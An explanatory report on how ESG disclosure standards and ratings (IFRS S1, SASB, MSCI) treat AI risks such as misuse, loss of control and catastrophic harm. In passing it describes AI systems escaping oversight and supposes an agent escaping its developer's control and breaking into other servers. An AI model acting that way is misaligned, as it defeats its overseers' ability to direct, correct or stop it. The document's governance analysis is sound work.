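# How ESG standards and ratings treat AI governance risk

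## What ESG standards and ratings do, and which AI risks to look for in them

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance. It covers matters such as carbon emissions, factory safety and board independence, which investors consider alongside a company's financial results. Standard-setters, rating agencies, the United Nations and lawmakers have all produced ESG frameworks. Some specify what a company should publish, while others grade the company, advise its shareholders how to vote, or describe how it should treat the people its business affects. Most of these frameworks are older than the AI systems now in wide use, so whether they cover a given AI risk often depends on wording written for other subjects.

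### The instruments and their users

A disclosure standard sets out what a company should report but does not score the company. Private bodies write most of these standards, companies and their auditors apply them, and investors and lenders read the resulting reports. One influential standard is IFRS S1, *General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2023), from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The ISSB belongs to the IFRS Foundation, which is also responsible for the accounting rules that companies use in most countries outside the United States. Under IFRS S1, a company describes how its board oversees sustainability risks, how those risks affect its strategy, how managers assess them, and which metrics and targets it uses. The ISSB cannot fine anyone, so a company that reports poorly faces penalties only where a government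 or regulator has made the standard compulsory. Elsewhere, the worst it can expect is that investors notice the poor reporting.

An ESG rating is a score or grade for how a company handles ESG risks or impacts. Commercial agencies such as MSCI and ISS compile and sell these ratings. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued its final rules for the business in November 2026. It counts asset managers, lenders and benchmark administrators (the firms that run market indices) among those who use ratings to allocate capital and manage risk. A company with a low grade can therefore lose its place in a fund or an index, or pay more to borrow.

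The UK rules on ESG ratings take effect in June 2028. According to Legal 500's *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers* (2026), a product can count as a rating whatever its seller calls it, if it has an established methodology and a defined ranking system. Rating agencies will have to publish information about their products, control conflicts of interest, and give a company at least two business days to review its first rating before publication. Agencies will still choose their own methods, so it seems that an agency could ignore AI and still comply.

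Voting advice affects the company more directly. Shareholders vote each year on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders, and a large fund holds shares in too many companies to study every ballot. Proxy advisers, chiefly ISS (Institutional Shareholder Services) and Glass Lewis, study the ballots and recommend how to vote. A poor result for the company means that a director loses votes or a proposal passes against the board's wishes.

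Several US states have tried to restrain this advice. Oklahoma passed a law requiring advisers that recommend a vote against management to disclose whether they relied on a written analysis of the financial benefits and costs. A federal judge blocked the law for ISS and Glass Lewis on 31 October 2026, the day before it was to take effect, and courts had already halted similar laws in Kansas, Indiana and Texas (Simpson Thacher, 2026). If such laws survived, advisers would find it more awkward to oppose a board over a danger to the public that had no clear financial cost to shareholders.

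The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe human-rights due diligence, a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports its harms to people's rights. Governments, campaigners and some investors hold companies to the Principles, but no official body grades compliance. A company that falls short may face public criticism or a formal complaint, and funds that have made the Principles a condition of investment may sell its shares.

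Legislatures can turn any of this into binding law. Legal 500's *ESG Insights* (2026) noted in November that EU member states were writing a simplified version of the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive into national law, but unevenly. Such laws are more open to legal challenge in the United States. On 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court suspended California's SB 261, which covers reporting of climate-related financial risk, and the part of SB 253 that covers emissions elsewhere in a company's value chain. It let the state keep requiring figures for emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. According to Simpson Thacher, the court treated those figures as commercial speech, which a state may regulate more freely, and the other disclosures as compelled non-commercial speech. An American law requiring companies to describe the dangers of their AI systems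 could well face the same objection.

### Financial and double materiality

Each framework needs a test, called materiality, for deciding which matters are important enough to include. Frameworks differ on whose losses count. The accounting firm EY (2025) observes that some stress how sustainability matters affect the company, others stress how the company affects the outside world, and some cover both.

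Under financial materiality, the test IFRS S1 uses, a company reports a matter if it could affect the company's prospects and so the decisions of the people who finance it. These decisions are whether to buy, sell or hold its shares and bonds, whether to lend to it, and how to vote. Under double materiality, which the EU's reporting rules use, a company also reports its significant effects on people or the environment, even where no investor would lose money.

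An invented example shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose that a company worth $3 trillion runs a 0.1% risk each year of an accident that would wipe it out and cost everyone else $30 trillion. The expected yearly loss is the probability multiplied by the damage:

- to shareholders, 0.001 × $3 trillion = $3 billion
- to everyone else, 0.001 × $30 trillion = $30 billion

Financial materiality counts only the $3 billion, about a tenth of the total. If managers could halve the risk by spending $5 billion a year, shareholders would save $1.5 billion in expected losses but lose $3.5 billion overall. A board that considered only its shareholders would therefore reject the programme, even though society as a whole would save $16.5 billion, more than three times the cost.

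Defenders of the financial test have a reasonable reply, which is that harm to others tends to come back to the company through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. IFRS S1 itself rests on this idea, since the ISSB treats a company's impacts on society and nature as a source of risk to the company. For moderate harms the reply holds up fairly well. A firm that does $1 billion of damage and has to pay for it will see the whole sum in its accounts. The mechanism fails once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, because shareholders can lose the value of their shares and nothing beyond it. In the example it makes no difference to them whether the accident costs other people $30 trillion or $300 trillion. (Investors who own a slice of the whole economy would feel some of that loss through their other holdings, but the test looks at one company at a time.)

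Even the $3 billion might never appear in a report, because IFRS S1 sets no numerical threshold for materiality. A possible future event is more likely to count as material if it is likely to happen and its effects would be large. Events many years off usually count for less, unless investors are watching that risk closely. However, a company must also consider whether low-probability, high-impact outcomes are material, individually or in combination. The ISSB gives the example of a supply chain with several possible causes of disruption, each too improbable to report by itself, though the combined risk may be material. Under these rules, a company with a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin could probably defend either disclosing that risk or omitting it. To apply the rules, someone at the company has to estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened.

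Double materiality takes the $30 billion into account, but it is still a test of what to report. The company still judges its own effects, and disclosing a danger does not by itself reduce it.

### The AI risks

Two documents with government backing help determine which AI risks a framework should cover. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and sorts its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The subjects it dropped are the ones closest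 to traditional ESG concerns.

The other document is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed when drafting it that it would apply to some 5 to 15 developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its summary that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, using a longer list of examples that includes major accidents, privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression, the environment and economic security.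 Another risk counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean a risk that results from the widespread use of AI across society, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking, but in EU law it means a risk of large-scale harm from the model itself. The table therefore uses plainer names for the risks.

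| AI risk | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, bias and content harms | Privacy and bias out of scope; scams and fake intimate images under malicious use | In the longer list of examples |
| Effects on energy, water and jobs | Jobs under systemic risks; environment out of scope | Environment and economic security in the longer list |
| Misuse | Malicious use: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation | Three of the four risks that developers must always assess |
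| Loss of control | Malfunctions | One of the four |
| Catastrophic harm | No heading of its own; a possible result of misuse or loss of control | "Major accidents" in the longer list; a possible result of the four |

Privacy, bias and content harms come from the use of personal data, unfair treatment by automated systems, and harmful or suppressed speech. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on weapons. The two categories overlap. People who make fake intimate images mean harm, but the images fit better with content harms because companies handle them with the same rules and staff as other abusive material. A framework that covers these images does not necessarily cover the risk that an AI model helps someone build a pathogen.

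The two documents define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Experts disagree widely about the danger. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The European Commission text describes the risk more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The broader definition is more useful for judging what a company should tell its investors, because it includes an AI system that acts outside its developer's or operator's authority in ways they cannot readily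 stop or correct, even if they later regain control.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control, in the severe sense they use. The system must have the abilities to escape oversight, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the chance. Outsiders can hardly check the first two. The third depends on ordinary business decisions about how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. A disclosure standard could require companies to report these decisions today.

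Catastrophic harm is death, damage or disruption on a very large scale, whether caused by misuse, loss of control or an accident. Neither document gives it a heading because it is defined more by size than by cause. It still deserves separate attention in ESG frameworks, because a framework might well count fraud against a bank's customers as misuse but have nothing in its scoring to distinguish that from an attack that disables a country's hospitals.

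### Four levels of coverage

A framework can cover a risk to four different degrees. The highest is to name the risk, as the ISSB's rules do with climate change. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2025) introduces the general standard, and a separate standard, IFRS S2, covers climate alone. Naming a risk makes it hard for a company to overlook but does not guarantee disclosure. Under IFRS S1, a company may leave out even information listed as a minimum requirement if it is not material.

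At the next level down, a framework covers some risks only through a general clause. For example, a manufacturer may depend on one supplier whose unsafe factory may have to close. IFRS S1 has no section on unsafe suppliers, but it requires a company to report any sustainability risk that could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects, and this risk might qualify. Where no specific ISSB standard exists, IFRS S1 requires the company to "refer to and consider" certain other sources of guidance. Disclosure then depends largely on whether managers recognise the risk and choose to call it material.

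Other risks appear in ratings only after an incident. For example, if a rating method for toll-road companies doesn't cover bridge safety, a bridge collapse would still lead the agency to open a controversy (its record of an incident or allegation against a company) and lower the score. IFRS S1 has a similar but milder mechanism. After a significant event, a company must reassess the affected risks throughout its value chain, even if it had no part in the event.

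A risk is absent from a framework when nothing in the framework would identify it. Suppose a plant lawfully discharges a chemical that slowly harms people downstream, and the discharge will never lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business. Under IFRS S1 the company does not have to report this harm, because the standard excludes risks that could not reasonably be expected to affect the company's prospects. The $30 trillion in the invented example is in much the same position. Recording it after the accident would not help anyone, because the company would no longer exist and its rating could not be cut.

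## The SASB industry standards

Companies that apply IFRS S1 must "refer to and consider" the 77 SASB disclosure standards, each of which covers one industry. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit body, issued them in November 2018. According to IAS Plus' *SASB issues industry-specific sustainability accounting standards* (2018), the board looked for the sustainability issues most likely to be financially material to the typical company in each industry. A coal producer and a bank therefore have different lists of issues, and neither list covers all of the company's effects on people or the environment.

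The IFRS Foundation's *Using ISSB Industry-based Guidance when applying ISSB Standards* (2025) lists four parts in each standard. The industry description explains which businesses the standard is for. Disclosure topics describe the risks and opportunities those businesses face. Each topic has metrics, which may be numbers or written accounts, and technical protocols define the metrics closely enough for two companies to measure in the same way. In the software standard, for example, the environmental footprint of hardware is a topic, and total energy consumed is one of its metrics. Under the protocol, the company reports this figure in gigajoules and includes any electricity it generates itself.

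The SASB standards are widely used. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on Enhancing the International Applicability of the SASB Standards* (2023) counted about 1,000 metrics and more than 3,100 organisations reporting with them, including about three quarters of the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide. NYU Stern's *Recommendations for ISSB/SASB, Policy-Makers, Investors and Corporate Leaders* (2025) describes the ISSB's standards, including the SASB metrics, as the most used voluntary reporting standard and adds that governments increasingly draw on them for mandatory rules.

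The ISSB became responsible for the SASB standards in August 2022, when the non-profit organisation that maintained them merged with the IFRS Foundation. The IFRS Foundation's *2024 Updates to the SASB Standards Taxonomy* (2024) records two later amendments. In June 2023 the ISSB aligned the climate content with IFRS S2, and in December 2023 it revised the rest. The IFRS Foundation's *ISSB updates to SASB Standards* describes the second revision as removing references to particular jurisdictions without significantly altering the topics. As of September 2026, the IFRS Foundation's *SASB standard-setting archive* listed no later change to the six standards for technology companies, so their topics date largely from 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

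A company that claims compliance with IFRS S1 must "refer to and consider" the SASB standards at two points. It must consider the SASB topics when it identifies its sustainability risks. If it identifies a risk that no ISSB standard covers, it must also consider the SASB metrics when it decides what to report. It may conclude that a topic or metric doesn't apply to its business. It may also choose a different metric that others in its industry or region use, if that would give investors more information.

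### What software and internet companies report

SASB has no industry category for AI developers. A company that sells access to a model would most naturally use the standard for Software & IT Services, and a company that runs a search engine or a social network would use the one for Internet Media & Services. In the metric code TC-SI-230a.1, TC stands for the Technology & Communications sector, SI for the software industry and 230 for data security, which has the same number in the internet standard (TC-IM-230a.1).

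The table shortens the topic names. Its software entries follow an index published by Fujitsu, a Japanese IT company, and its internet entries follow those of IAC, an American internet and media group. The last column describes the software metrics. Where the internet standard has the same topic, its metrics are the same or similar.

| Topic | Software | Internet | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
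| Environmental footprint of hardware | TC-SI-130a.1 to .3 | TC-IM-130a | Energy and water use; how environmental factors affect data-centre planning |
| Privacy and freedom of expression | TC-SI-220a.1 to .5 | TC-IM-220a | Advertising and privacy policies; users whose data it uses for secondary purposes; legal losses over privacy; police requests for data; countries that require monitoring or censorship |
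| Data security | TC-SI-230a.1 and .2 | TC-IM-230a | Data breaches and users affected; how it finds and handles security risks |
| Workforce | TC-SI-330a.1 to .3 | TC-IM-330a | Foreign and offshore staff; employee engagement; gender and ethnic mix |
| Competition | TC-SI-520a.1 | TC-IM-520a | Losses from proceedings over anticompetitive behaviour |
| Systemic risks from technology disruptions | TC-SI-550a.1 and .2 | None | Outages and customer downtime; business continuity risks |

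The standards cover energy and water in the most detail. Under TC-SI-130a, a company reports how much energy it uses, what shares come from the grid and from renewable sources, and how much of its water comes from regions where supplies are scarce. These totals include the energy and water that data centres use to train and run AI models, but the company need not report that use separately from its other computing.

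Privacy also has its own topic, though SASB wrote the metrics with online advertising in mind. TC-SI-220a.2 counts the users whose information a company uses for secondary purposes. A company that trained a model on its customers' messages might have to count those customers, if it accepted that training is a secondary purpose. The other privacy metrics mostly concern lawsuits and governments. For example, TC-SI-220a.5 lists the countries where the state requires a company to monitor, block or censor its services. It doesn't cover harmful speech or other kinds of suppressed speech.

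SASB's software and IT services standard has no metric for AI bias. The nearest is TC-SI-330a.3, which gives the gender and ethnic mix of the company's employees. A hiring tool that rejected qualified women would not affect this figure unless the company used the tool on its own applicants. The workforce metrics also leave out AI's effect on jobs at other companies, because they cover only the developer's staff. If a customer replaced 500 clerks with the developer's software, the developer's figures would not show it.

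The data security metric, TC-SI-230a.1, counts a company's own data breaches, so it doesn't capture misuse of a developer's model against others. If criminals used the model to steal records from a hospital, the developer would not count the breach because the hospital suffered it.

The activity metrics, which show the size of a business and are separate from the disclosure topics, include the company's data processing capacity (TC-SI-000.B). EU law uses the amount of computation used in training as a first test of whether a model is among the most advanced, so in principle this figure could help indicate how capable a company's AI might be. But a company may state its capacity in rack space or square feet of data centre, and it doesn't report how much of that capacity it uses for AI.

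Semiconductor and hardware companies make the machines that AI developers depend on. The Semiconductors standard deals mainly with factories and materials, including greenhouse gases, energy, water, waste and workers' health. The Hardware standard covers product security, staff diversity, product life cycles and conditions at suppliers. Neither has a topic for who buys the chips or how buyers use them, although a chipmaker would be most likely to contribute to misuse through its sales.

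Companies that report against a SASB standard don't always give a figure for every metric. Fujitsu's index has a dash beside 5 of the 16 software metrics, including the one for downtime, and a reader cannot tell whether the dash means "none" or "not published". IAC's index for 2021 is clearer, with "Information unavailable" beside employee engagement, the share of foreign staff and losses over anticompetitive behaviour.

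### Systemic risk as downtime

The software topic "Managing Systemic Risks from Technology Disruptions" is about service outages, though its title might suggest that it covers the dangers of AI. The ISSB's *Draft IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2022) reproduced its text, presumably because storms and floods are among the causes of outages. The topic reflects a concern that companies have moved their computing from their own servers to those of a few cloud providers, so a programming error or failed server at one provider can stop many customers from working at once. The consequences are worse if those customers are banks or utilities.

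This is a reasonable concern, but it is not what either the EU or the *International AI Safety Report* means by "systemic risk". The text barely mentions AI. The industry description mentions machine learning once, in a list of new business models alongside cloud computing and big data analysis.

TC-SI-550a.1 has three components. An interruption of more than 10 minutes and up to 30 minutes is a performance issue. Anything longer is a service disruption. The company counts both, and then reports total customer downtime, which is the length of each disruption multiplied by the number of licences affected. Suppose that a cloud service with 1 million licences fails for 45 minutes:

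- 45 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day = 0.03125 days
- 0.03125 days × 1,000,000 licences = 31,250 licence-days

Suppose a developer's service stays up all year, but one of its AI models helps an attacker break into a water company and shut off a city's supply. The developer would report no performance issues, no service disruptions and zero licence-days of customer downtime. That report would be accurate, because the metric measures reliability.

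The metric could even count against a developer that acts responsibly, because it covers planned as well as unplanned interruptions. If the developer discovered the attack and took its model offline for 45 minutes to stop it, it would have to report the full 31,250 licence-days, while a competitor that left a similar model running would report nothing. A company must also describe the length, extent and root cause of each significant disruption and what it did to prevent another, so the first developer could explain the shutdown, but an investor who compared only the numbers would still think worse of it.

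(The protocol has a smaller oddity too. Its heading promises downtime from performance issues as well as disruptions, but the definition multiplies only disruptions. Read literally, a 25-minute outage across the same million licences adds one performance issue and no downtime, where the formula would otherwise give about 17,400 licence-days.)

The protocol mentions cyberattacks only as a possible cause of outages, alongside technical failures and bad weather. The report would therefore include an incident in which an AI agent escaped its developer's control and crashed the developer's own cloud service for an hour, along with the root cause. It would not include the same agent breaking into another company's servers if the developer's service kept running.

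Under TC-SI-550a.2, a company describes the risks to its business continuity and what it does about them. It may also estimate how much it could lose, how likely the loss is and over what period. Investors would need this sort of estimate for a rare disaster caused by AI, but here it is optional and covers only interruptions to the company's own operations.

### The content-governance project

SASB's 2018 technology standards had no metrics for terrorist material, disinformation or hate speech on internet platforms. SASB tried to fill this gap with a research project, which began in December 2019 and is described in its *Content Moderation on Internet Platforms*. Chief Investment Officer, a trade magazine, reported that investors feared platforms would lose advertisers by handling such material badly, and that moderating it needed expensive machine learning or extra staff. About three quarters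 of the 20 largest internet media companies had some exposure to the problem.

The staff first had to define the problem. In November 2020 SASB published a classification that divided it into four parts: harmful content, freedom of expression, users' privacy, and the health of the workers who review the content. The classification did not assess the financial effects on companies, which SASB would have to establish before changing a standard. By then the board had approved a second project, to revise the Internet Media & Services standard.

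That project proved difficult, and the minutes in SASB's *Content Governance in the Internet Media & Services Industry* show why. In July 2021 some board members supported a separate topic for content governance, while others doubted that the proposed topics would deal properly with free expression and government requests for data. In March 2022 the board discussed a metric for platforms' spending on content governance, and members noted that it would be hard to decide which expenses to count. In June 2022 the staff recommended a new disclosure topic with five metrics. The board still had doubts about the spending metric and the data that a proposed content moderation table would collect, and wanted to consult a wider range of experts.

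SASB had no time left to settle any of this. It published the changes as recommendations, skipping its usual next step of an exposure draft (a proposed text for public comment), and handed the project to the ISSB on 1 August 2022.

The ISSB has not adopted the recommendations. As of September 2026, the archive's only updates to the internet standard since the handover were from 2023, and they dealt with climate and references to particular jurisdictions. At least one company, IAC, went ahead without waiting for the ISSB. In its 2022 index it reported under the heading "Content Governance & Freedom of Expression", using a code, TC-IM-260a.3, that seems to come from the recommendations. That index placed the new topic directly after privacy, but in the 2024 index data security follows privacy.

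The project took two and a half years to go from research to recommendations, which then went unadopted for more than four years, even though content governance was an easier case than catastrophic harm from AI. Platforms had already lost advertisers and paid moderators, so SASB could look for evidence in their accounts, and the problem affected most large companies in the industry. An AI catastrophe that has not happened has no recorded costs, and the danger comes from a small number of companies. A test built around the typical company in an industry will tend to leave out such a risk, since the typical software company does not train advanced models.

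A metric for safety spending would have the same problem, because the figure would depend on how each company divided its spending between safety and commercial work. For example, if a developer pays engineers to make its model follow instructions more reliably, some of that work makes the model safer and some makes it sell better.

The 2023 revision does not show that the ISSB rejected the content-governance topic, because the revision had a narrow purpose and the ISSB was issuing its first two standards at the same time. ISSB staff also consider earlier SASB projects when choosing which industries to revise, so the unfinished work may be one reason the technology standards are next to be revised.

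### The decision to revise the technology standards

On 22 July 2026 all 12 members of the ISSB voted to revise the six standards in the Technology & Communications sector (ISSB, 2026). The sector covers software, internet media, semiconductors, hardware, telecommunications and contract electronics manufacturing. The next step was to begin preparing an exposure draft.

The vote followed a recommendation in the ISSB's *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), a staff paper that does not represent the board's own views. The ISSB had been revising the SASB standards in phases since July 2024, starting with 12 industries, and the staff considered three ways to continue:

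1. Revise everything in the six technology standards, from the industry descriptions to the technical protocols.
2. Take one or more subjects and revise them across all 77 standards. The staff's examples were AI, child and forced labour, nature, and the circular economy.
3. Review the industries and disclosure topics in all 77 standards, but leave the metrics alone.

The staff recommended the first option mainly because it was manageable. In the first phase the ISSB had combined full revisions of some standards with smaller changes to many others, and people had struggled to comment on so much at once. Reviewing a subject across every industry would repeat the problem. The staff also doubted that anyone could judge whether a topic belonged in an industry's standard before reviewing how the standard described that industry.

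They also had evidence of demand. Members of the ISSB's Investor Advisory Group had named technology as a priority, and the sector made up 38% of the S&P Global 1200 by market value in April 2026, compared with 16% for finance, the next largest. Twenty companies accounted for 74% of the technology sector's value, or about 28% of the entire index (0.74 × 0.38), so an investor who holds the index would find it hard to avoid these companies' risks.

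The staff paper lists "the effects of artificial intelligence" among the social issues facing technology companies, alongside data privacy and cybersecurity. The staff describe the widespread adoption of AI as a large-scale change that these companies are exposed to, and they single out its effects on the workforce. They also expect the ISSB to learn about AI from revising the technology standards, and what it learns could inform its next consultation on priorities and later updates for other industries. The paper does not mention misuse, loss of control or catastrophic harm.

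I would not read much into this omission, because the staff were arguing for a choice of sector and had no need to list the hazards of AI. But the examples they chose are close to subjects that SASB already covers. If the standards come to address misuse, it will most likely be through cybersecurity, because a revised topic could include attacks that a company's products make possible as well as attacks on the company. Nothing in the paper suggests that the staff had this in mind.

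The staff's choice was probably better than a cross-industry review of AI for addressing the more dangerous risks, misuse and loss of control. These risks begin with the models, and the companies that build them are in this sector or close to it. A cross-industry review would have better covered the use of AI in hospitals, banks and power stations, where a failure can do the most damage. Those industries will have to wait for a later phase, if the ISSB decides on one.

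The ISSB also has room to write a suitable topic, because its revision can change disclosure topics, metrics and even the way SASB divides the sector into industries. It could give developers of advanced models their own industry, or add a topic to the software standard that applies only to companies that train such models. In either case, the topic would not have to be relevant to the typical software company.

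Of the 20 largest companies in the sector, 16 have their headquarters in the United States, where federal rules do not require IFRS S1. Many leading technology companies would therefore apply the new text only by choice, or because a foreign subsidiary had to. The staff also see this concentration as a possible source of bias towards one country, which they hope to correct by consulting widely.

The text will not come quickly either. In the first phase, the ISSB took a year to publish its first exposure draft, in July 2025, and a year later the staff were still reviewing the comments. At the same pace, a draft for technology companies would appear around July 2027 and the final standards no earlier than the second half of 2028. The staff want the work substantially complete before the ISSB's next work plan, which they expect to begin in 2028, so they presumably hope to work faster.

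### Whether IFRS S1 already covers catastrophic risk

The omissions in the SASB standards arguably matter little, because the general clause in IFRS S1 already covers AI catastrophes. The SASB standards only help companies find the risks that the clause covers. The IFRS Foundation states that they add no requirements, and that a company which finds the SASB topics inapplicable must still give investors the information they need. On this view, a developer would have to disclose that its model might cause a disaster big enough to bankrupt the company, even if the software standard leaves that risk out.

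This reading of the rules seems right to me. A topic's absence from the standards does not exempt a company from disclosing it. Developers would also find it hard to claim not to know about such risks, since those that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess them anyway. They already have the information, so the only question is whether they share it with investors.

The difficulty is how many judgements come between the rule and the report. A developer that applied IFRS S1 conscientiously would go through roughly these steps:

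1. It decides which SASB industry fits its business and reads through the topics. None of them mentions misuse or loss of control.
2. It asks whether it has any sustainability risks beyond those topics. As the IFRS Foundation acknowledges on its SASB website, IFRS S1 covers all sustainability risks without specifying what they are, so the company must decide whether a dangerous model counts as one or is simply a product risk.
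3. It decides whether the risk could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects.
4. If so, it decides which information about the risk is material.
5. It then works out how to present that information. No ISSB standard covers AI and no SASB metric fits, so it must use its own judgement or borrow a metric from another framework.

The company can stop at any of the first four steps and still maintain that it followed the standard. Of two developers with nearly identical models, one could publish several pages on the danger and the other nothing, and an investor would have no easy way to tell whether the second had less to report. The IFRS Foundation says that responsibility for deciding what is material "ultimately rests with the reporting entity". The people making that decision have reasons to prefer silence, because disclosure could lower the share price or give plaintiffs evidence to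 use in court.

Defenders of the general clause can point out that a named topic gives companies much the same freedom. A company could consider a topic called "misuse of AI models", decide it was immaterial, and report nothing. The dashes and gaps in the Fujitsu and IAC indexes suggest that companies do leave out metrics they cannot or would rather not report.

Naming the risk would still change the second step, where I expect most companies to stop. No one could claim that misuse fell outside sustainability, because the ISSB would have settled the point. A regulator or auditor could ask to see how the company had considered the topic, and investors would notice which developers had left it out. If the standard included a metric, such as the number of serious misuse incidents or the systems a model can act on without human approval, investors could also compare developers. The present standards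 name user privacy and server downtime and attach metrics to them, but whether a company covers misuse and loss of control depends on the general clause and on how willing the company is to apply it.

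## MSCI's ESG ratings

Companies that use the SASB standards decide which risks to report, but a rating agency chooses which risks to grade them on. MSCI, an American firm best known for its stock market indexes, grades about 9,000 issuers from AAA to CCC and uses the grades to build some of its indexes. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) describes a rating as an opinion of how a company manages "financially relevant" ESG risks and opportunities, which is close to the financial materiality of IFRS S1.

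Version 5.0 of the model replaced that edition on 23 March 2026. MSCI's published changes affect how it fills in several of the scores but not the order of the steps.

### From key issues to a letter

1. MSCI picks the key issues, which are the subjects on which it scores a company. There are 33. Six concern governance and apply to everyone: board, pay, ownership and control, accounting, business ethics, and tax transparency. The other 27 are environmental or social, and each company gets between two and seven of them, depending mainly on which of 163 sub-industries it belongs to.
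2. Each environmental or social issue gets a weight. Governance is weighted as a whole, at no less than 33%.
3. For each environmental or social risk, MSCI scores the company's exposure from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
4. It scores the company's management of the risk from 0 to 10, where 10 is best practice, and subtracts points for controversies.
5. It combines the two into a key issue score, which is 7 − (exposure − management). Any exposure below 2 counts as 2. Governance works differently, since every company starts with 10 and loses points for shortcomings.
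6. It takes the weighted average of all these scores.
7. It rescales the average from 0 to 10 against companies in the same industry.
8. It converts the result to a letter. The scale has seven equal bands, so AAA starts at 8.571, AA at 7.143, A at 5.714, BBB at 4.286, BB at 2.857 and B at 1.429, with CCC below that. An internal committee reviews the result in certain predefined cases.

The formula in step 5 means that a heavily exposed company must manage a risk better than a lightly exposed one to earn the same score. MSCI (2026) illustrated it in slides for a February webinar, using the privacy and data security score of an American consumer electronics company. Ten indicators make up the company's practices score. Eight earn the full 10 points. The other two, which cover its response to data breaches and its checks on suppliers, earn 5 each and carry weights of 11.7% and 7.5%. The slide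 does not explain every number, but 8.5 appears to be the exposure score:

- practices: 10 − (5 × 0.117) − (5 × 0.075) = 9.04, or about 9.0
- management, after a deduction of 1.3 for controversies: 9.0 − 1.3 = 7.7
- key issue score: 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) = 6.2

Invented numbers can take this the rest of the way to a letter. Suppose that privacy carries 25% of the weight, governance carries 35% and scores 5.0, and the remaining issues carry 40% and score 6.0 on average. Suppose also that the industry's benchmarks, the averages that MSCI treats as 0 and 10, are 3.4 and 6.4:

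- weighted average: (0.25 × 6.2) + (0.35 × 5.0) + (0.40 × 6.0) = 5.70
- adjusted score: (5.70 − 3.4) ÷ (6.4 − 3.4) × 10 = 7.67, which is AA

Without the controversy, the adjusted score would have been 8.75, or AAA. In the 2024 version of the privacy method, the largest possible deduction was 5 points, which would have left this company at 4.58, or BBB. Even the worst privacy scandal would therefore have lowered its rating by three grades on the seven-grade scale, if nothing else in the rating had changed.

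### Key issues for technology companies

MSCI publishes an Industry Materiality Map that lists the key issues for each sub-industry and how much each contributes to the rating. MSCI chooses the issues by estimating how much harm each line of business does to people or the environment. For health and safety, its 2024 methodology uses fatality rates, which average 0.45 per 1,000 employees in underground coal mines and 0.13 in surface mines. An issue typically becomes a candidate for a sub-industry when the average company there ranks at or above the 80th percentile of all sub-industries on that issue.

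By this rule one would expect privacy to matter for software and internet companies, which hold a great deal of personal data, and water for chipmakers, whose factories use a lot of it. The consumer electronics company in the February slides has four social issues: privacy and data security, human capital development, supply chain labour standards, and controversial sourcing. Whatever the map assigns to an AI developer has to come from the same 33 issues, and none of them is about AI. These are the closest:

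| AI risk | Nearest environmental or social key issues |
|---|---|
| Privacy, bias and content harms | Privacy & Data Security; none for bias or content |
| Effects on energy, water and jobs | Carbon Emissions, Water Stress; Human Capital Development and Labor Management for the company's own workforce |
| Misuse | Product Safety & Quality, if MSCI treats misuse as a defect |
| Loss of control | Product Safety & Quality, on the same condition |
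| Catastrophic harm | None |

It would be hard to get an AI issue onto the map by the usual route, because there are no past losses to measure and few companies train advanced models. SASB's test of the typical company tends to miss catastrophic risk for the same reasons. Within a company, MSCI weights each line of business by its share of sales, assets or operations. If revenue were the measure, a dangerous model that brought in 2% of a conglomerate's revenue would count for about 2% of the conglomerate's exposure.

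MSCI has previously scored companies on a danger to society at large. Its *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) shows that the model had a key issue called Financial System Instability until November 2020, when MSCI removed it while rebuilding the governance scores. This is a reasonable precedent for a key issue about AI catastrophes, since a banking crisis also starts with a few firms and harms people who never dealt with them. The 2020 rebuild also introduced Community Relations, and MSCI has added no environmental or social key issue since.

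### What earns points

Privacy & Data Security is the key issue most clearly connected to AI. MSCI (2024), in its paper on how it scores the issue, listed the main things that earn a company management points:

- certification of its information security to a recognised standard such as ISO 27001, ideally for more than 80% of its operations
- privacy training for all employees, including contractors
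- a named body responsible for the subject, such as a board committee
- a plan for responding to data breaches
- regular security audits
- a commitment to collect as little data as possible, and none from third parties unless the law requires it
- consent before it sells personal data or passes it to others
- customers' rights to see, correct and delete their data
- a data protection policy that covers the whole business
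- data protection requirements for suppliers, with inspections

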